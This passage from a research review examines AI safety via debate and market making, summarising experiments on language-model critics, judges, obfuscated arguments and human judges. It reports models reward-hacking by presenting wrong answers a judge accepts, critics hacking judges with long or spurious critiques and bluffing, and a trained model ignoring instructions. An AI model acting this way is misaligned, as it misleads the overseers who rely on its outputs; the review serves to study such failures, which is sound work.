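| Qwen3.5-122B (Alibaba) | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B (Alibaba) | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2, not significant |

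With simpler instructions for the judge, the first gain falls to 7.3, because the judge then does better without a critic.

Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. All the debaters were better at checking solutions than at producing them, scoring 76 to 91 per cent as checkers but solving 60 to 74 per cent of the problems. In the two pairings where debate failed, the judge could already classify solutions about as well as the critic, so the critic could add little.

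In the three successful pairings, the judge's score ended up within 0.03 of the critic's own. Elasky and colleagues also replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger model that played the debaters. The new judge scored much higher in consultancy (0.805 instead of 0.692) but hardly any higher in debate, where a critic was present (0.837 instead of 0.833). This suggests that the critic's own mistakes limited the judge's score in debate.

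Nobody designed the flaws in these solutions to be hard to find. A critic can refute any wrong program by naming an input on which it fails. The critics missed some flaws, but the experiment does not show whether a longer search would have found them.

The obfuscated arguments problem could arise even in a short exchange between a proposer and a critic, although programming problems and puzzles offer few opportunities for it. Elasky and colleagues write that the problem "does not directly apply" to their protocol, because the theory assumes a single argument with a single rebuttal and particular differences in computing power. This reason is unconvincing, since prover-estimator debate can run through many levels, and the problem that Barnes and Christiano described requires only an opponent who can't locate the flaw.

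### Blind spots that similar models share

When the critics were wrong, they had mostly approved bad solutions and had rarely invented flaws in good ones. This may be because the critic was a copy of the model that wrote the solution, and a copy may misread a problem the same way the original did. The experiment cannot test this explanation, because the proposer, critic and judge came from the same developer in every pairing.

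Adding more critics helps little if they share a blind spot. Five critics that all miss the same wrong solutions find no more than one does, and rewarding them helps only if it leads them to look for flaws in places they hadn't checked.

Some evidence suggests that mixing models helps, although it comes from judges, not critics. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had panels of language models read a debate about a scientific or technological development, discuss it among themselves and then answer a question. They instructed some judges to start with a true belief and others with a false one. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent in panels of seven different models. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy went from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent, a drop small enough to be chance.

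On the panels of copies, judges in the minority abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones (16.5 per cent of the time against 8.6 per cent). On the mixed panels, they abandoned wrong answers more often (27.8 per cent against 11.1 per cent). Carro and colleagues also gave the mixed judges different demographic personas, which may explain part of the difference.

A mixed group of critics might catch errors that copies of one model share, but it would not help with a flaw that none of them can feasibly find.

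### What reward changes in a critic

To see what reward adds, researchers have to train the critic. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this with competition-style mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses an AI judge's verdicts as the reward. Its main weakness is reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task well. Judge hacking is when a debater wins by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of by being right.

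In the experiment, Alice solves a problem and Bob writes a short critique. The judge votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the share against her. A single model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both roles and learns from both. The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays fixed during training and can solve about two thirds of the problems itself. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison run.

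Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she learned to present wrong answers in ways the judge accepted. With Bob, her accuracy peaked slightly higher and stayed there.

| What Alice's reward came from | Her highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge after reading Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Bob closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the truth. Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that accuracy did not collapse afterwards, because without the correct answers nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

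Training Bob with rewards made him less likely to concede that Alice was right. He often did so early in training but rarely by the end. Kenton and colleagues tried telling Bob to confirm correct solutions and criticise only flaws that mattered, and also tried telling him to present the strongest evidence against Alice. After training, he behaved the same way under both sets of instructions. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, training with rewards also led her to ignore the instruction and solve the problems.

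Bob gets a higher reward whenever the judge votes against Alice, whether or not she is wrong. He learned to point out steps she had skipped and claims she had not justified. He also learned to quibble about the wording of the problem, which sometimes won him a few votes but seldom a majority.

It is less clear that the reward made Bob better at finding errors. Kenton and colleagues played earlier and later versions of Alice and Bob against each other, and Bob seemed to stop improving after roughly the first quarter of training. To check whether he could do better, they ran a separate experiment that used the real answers to reward him for classifying Alice's solutions correctly, and he learned to do this accurately. This more direct reward developed an ability that the debate reward had not fully developed.

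This is good evidence that reward can improve a critic when the critic has a feasible way to check the answer. It is weaker evidence that reward helps the critic locate flaws, because Bob can discover that Alice's answer is wrong by solving the problem himself and comparing results, without identifying her mistake.

Researchers disagree about how much it matters to train the critic. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a critic that did not learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic, and they conclude that training the two together is essential. But they also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who found that adding a critic improved accuracy but optimising it added little. Gould and colleagues imitated training by generating many outputs and keeping the best. This method can only select objections the model already makes some of the time, while actual training can teach it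 new ones. Neither result shows how many more real flaws a rewarded critic finds.

### Whether the judge recognises a flaw

Much of the early evidence for debate came from experiments in which the judge had to answer questions about a hidden passage that the debaters could read and quote. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat consultancy in this setup. As Elasky and colleagues point out, the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, so part of it probably came from giving the judge evidence, not from better checking. Debaters who can read the passage also have little trouble finding the relevant line, so we can learn little from these experiments about flaws that are hard to find.

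Even a judge that can see everything has to decide how to use the critic's objection. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict, and recorded how often it had worked through the solution itself. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges did so in at least 91 per cent of these cases after a full debate. In the other two, the rate fell once a critic was present, from 82 to 31 per cent for gpt-oss-20B and from 67 to 53 per cent for Qwen3-4B. These judges summarised the critic's disagreement instead of checking whether it was right.

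A judge like this could miss a flaw even after the critic had found it. But in both pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at classifying solutions. Five pairings are too few to tell which failure mattered more.

Kenton and colleagues tested recognition more directly. They rewarded Bob for persuading the judge of the correct verdict on Alice's solution, whether by defending or refuting her. He improved only slowly, although he could learn to classify the same kind of solution accurately. They suspect that the judge was stubborn or that its votes were too noisy to learn from. They add that when Alice's derivation is flawed, convincing a judge of the true solution seems considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots.

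Bob's problem may differ from that of a debater facing an obfuscated argument, who cannot show the judge a particular flawed step. The judge may have ignored Bob when he named the flawed step, or Bob may never have found it. The published results do not show which happened.

### When the critic hacks the judge

A critic can win without finding a flaw if the judge is easily misled. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic, Bob, wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to this kind of judge hacking by default unless designers restrict the players. They restored the balance by limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words.

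As they acknowledge, the limit can stop the critic from explaining a subtle error in enough detail, even when a fuller explanation would have helped the judge. It therefore excludes some sound objections as well as empty ones.

Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) that went less well. The model that solved the problems became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and judge hacking got worse during training. An important difference is that this model could already solve most of its problems at the start. This may have encouraged the spurious objections, since a critic that faces mostly correct solutions can get much reward only by getting the judge to reject them.

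Letting Alice reply to Bob's critique can help when the judge is weak. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to under fifty words. Bob then relied mainly on bluffing, and the judge was easily swayed. When Alice could reply, the judge's verdicts became more reliable, and her accuracy on new problems came close to her accuracy under the normal judge without replies. Under the normal judge, replies made no difference. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that, in the pairings where debate helped, further speeches after the critic's opening left 94 to 99 per cent of verdicts unchanged.

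The mathematics problems contained no deliberately hidden flaws, and the judge ruled only on the final answer. A critic able to solve a problem could always tell whether Alice had got it wrong. The experiment shows that an opponent can keep poor arguments from misleading a judge, but it doesn't show what happens when the opponent has no feasible way to check.

### Human judges

Participants in the study by Carro and colleagues judged debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments. In one debate, about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, one side claimed that the policy restricted an existing market, and the other claimed that it supported exploratory research. Each debater made three statements of at most 100 words. Participants chose between the two claims before reading the debate and again afterwards.

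The study had 507 participants across five set-ups, roughly a hundred in each. Among those who read a debate and answered alone, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Among those who questioned a single consultant, who might be defending either claim, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which is no real change.

The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but debate may have done more to weaken wrong beliefs than to establish right ones. The group had started below chance, so if everyone had answered the second time by tossing a coin, accuracy would still have risen to about 50 per cent, more than half of the actual gain. With about a hundred people, the final score of 57.6 per cent is not clearly better than chance.

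Combining judgments worked better. When Carro and colleagues grouped participants and weighted each person's vote by stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Individual judges who were at least 85 per cent confident after a debate were right three quarters of the time, although they gave only about 28 per cent of the answers. Confidence might not indicate accuracy for obfuscated arguments, in which nearly every step a judge checks is correct.

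Language models gave mixed results on the same debates. When the models were not told what to believe, GPT-5.2 chose the right claim 84.9 per cent of the time before the debate and 90.4 per cent afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though this could be chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, its accuracy fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent.

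The contrast with people is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. A judge who starts at 85 per cent has less room to improve through debate, and more room to get worse, than one who starts at 41 per cent. The implanted beliefs also differ from a person's, because a model that sticks to a false belief may just be following its instructions.

These debates tested little besides recognition, because nobody had to search a long argument for a hidden flaw. The researchers assigned each debater its claim, and a knowledgeable debater could refute a false claim by recalling a fact.

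### Market making without training

Two implementations of market making use current language models, but neither trains them. *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024) is a small working example written for a course on AI alignment. It shows that openly available models can play the roles of M and Adv. It omits reinforcement learning and weight updates, so M is never trained to predict the judge and Adv is never trained on a reward. Holmes acknowledges that the project does not evaluate whether the scheme works.

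The experiment in *From Competition to Coordination* is larger. A model acting as M gives an answer, its reasoning and a number between 0 and 1. A copy of the model, called the trader, then writes one sentence meant to move that number as far as possible. M reads all the trader's arguments so far and answers again. The two take turns until M has made ten judgments or its last three numbers lie within 0.2 of one another. The researchers then compare M's last answer with its first.

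The experiment covered sixteen models and used questions about common misconceptions, everyday ethics and common sense. Alibaba's Qwen models improved most, gaining an average of 6 to 10 percentage points depending on the set of questions. The average change ranged from a 1-point loss to a 2.7-point gain for OpenAI's models, and from a 0.9-point loss to a 5-point gain for Meta's Llama models. Individual results varied widely. Qwen 14B gained 20 points on questions about justice, while gpt-oss-120B got slightly worse on four of the five sets.

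This procedure differs from *AI safety via market making* in almost every part that matters for hidden flaws. M states its own opinion instead of predicting a separate judge's, so the "price" shows only how far a model changes its mind when another copy argues with it. The trader gets instructions, including not to make up information, but no reward. The researchers say they assumed good faith on both sides and did not explore deceptive traders.

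The reported gains may not come from the trader. M might correct some mistakes just by trying again, and the experiment has no comparison in which M reconsiders its answer repeatedly on its own. The stopping rule is also loose enough to count predictions of 0.45, 0.60 and 0.45 as an equilibrium, although M's answer changes from no to yes and back. The paper claims an advantage over debate of up to 8 per cent but does not include the debate results behind it.

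None of the questions requires searching through a long argument. A trader that knows the right answer can correct a common misconception in one sentence. The results therefore do not show what a trained adversary would do with an obfuscated argument, or what a trained M would learn to predict when the adversary failed.

### Prover-estimator debate and deliberately hidden flaws

No experiment with trained models appears to have tested deliberately obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou came closest with their training runs on prover-estimator debate, but they built no set of arguments with hidden flaws and did not measure obfuscation. They also saved compute by keeping the argument trees shallow, which removes most of the places where a flaw could be hidden.

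Their Alice barely learned to play. Training hardly changed her from the original model, and her average reward stayed mostly below zero. Because she had not learned to exploit errors in Bob's probabilities, the experiment can't show whether Bob would withstand an Alice who had. In a sample debate from a larger version with three billion parameters, Alice's subclaims were barely related to the claims they were meant to support, and Bob gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level. A version with eight billion parameters took four days to train for 120 rounds and did no better.

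Guan and Hou recommend first making the protocol work on ordinary questions, then testing it on deep argument trees that have hidden flaws and some steps that take much more work to check than others. The test would also have to establish how hard the flaws are to find, since a critic that misses a planted error may only have been careless. Factoring offers one way to do this. Researchers who multiply two large primes know which range contains each factor, so they know which step of the argument is false, while models given only the product cannot feasibly work it out.
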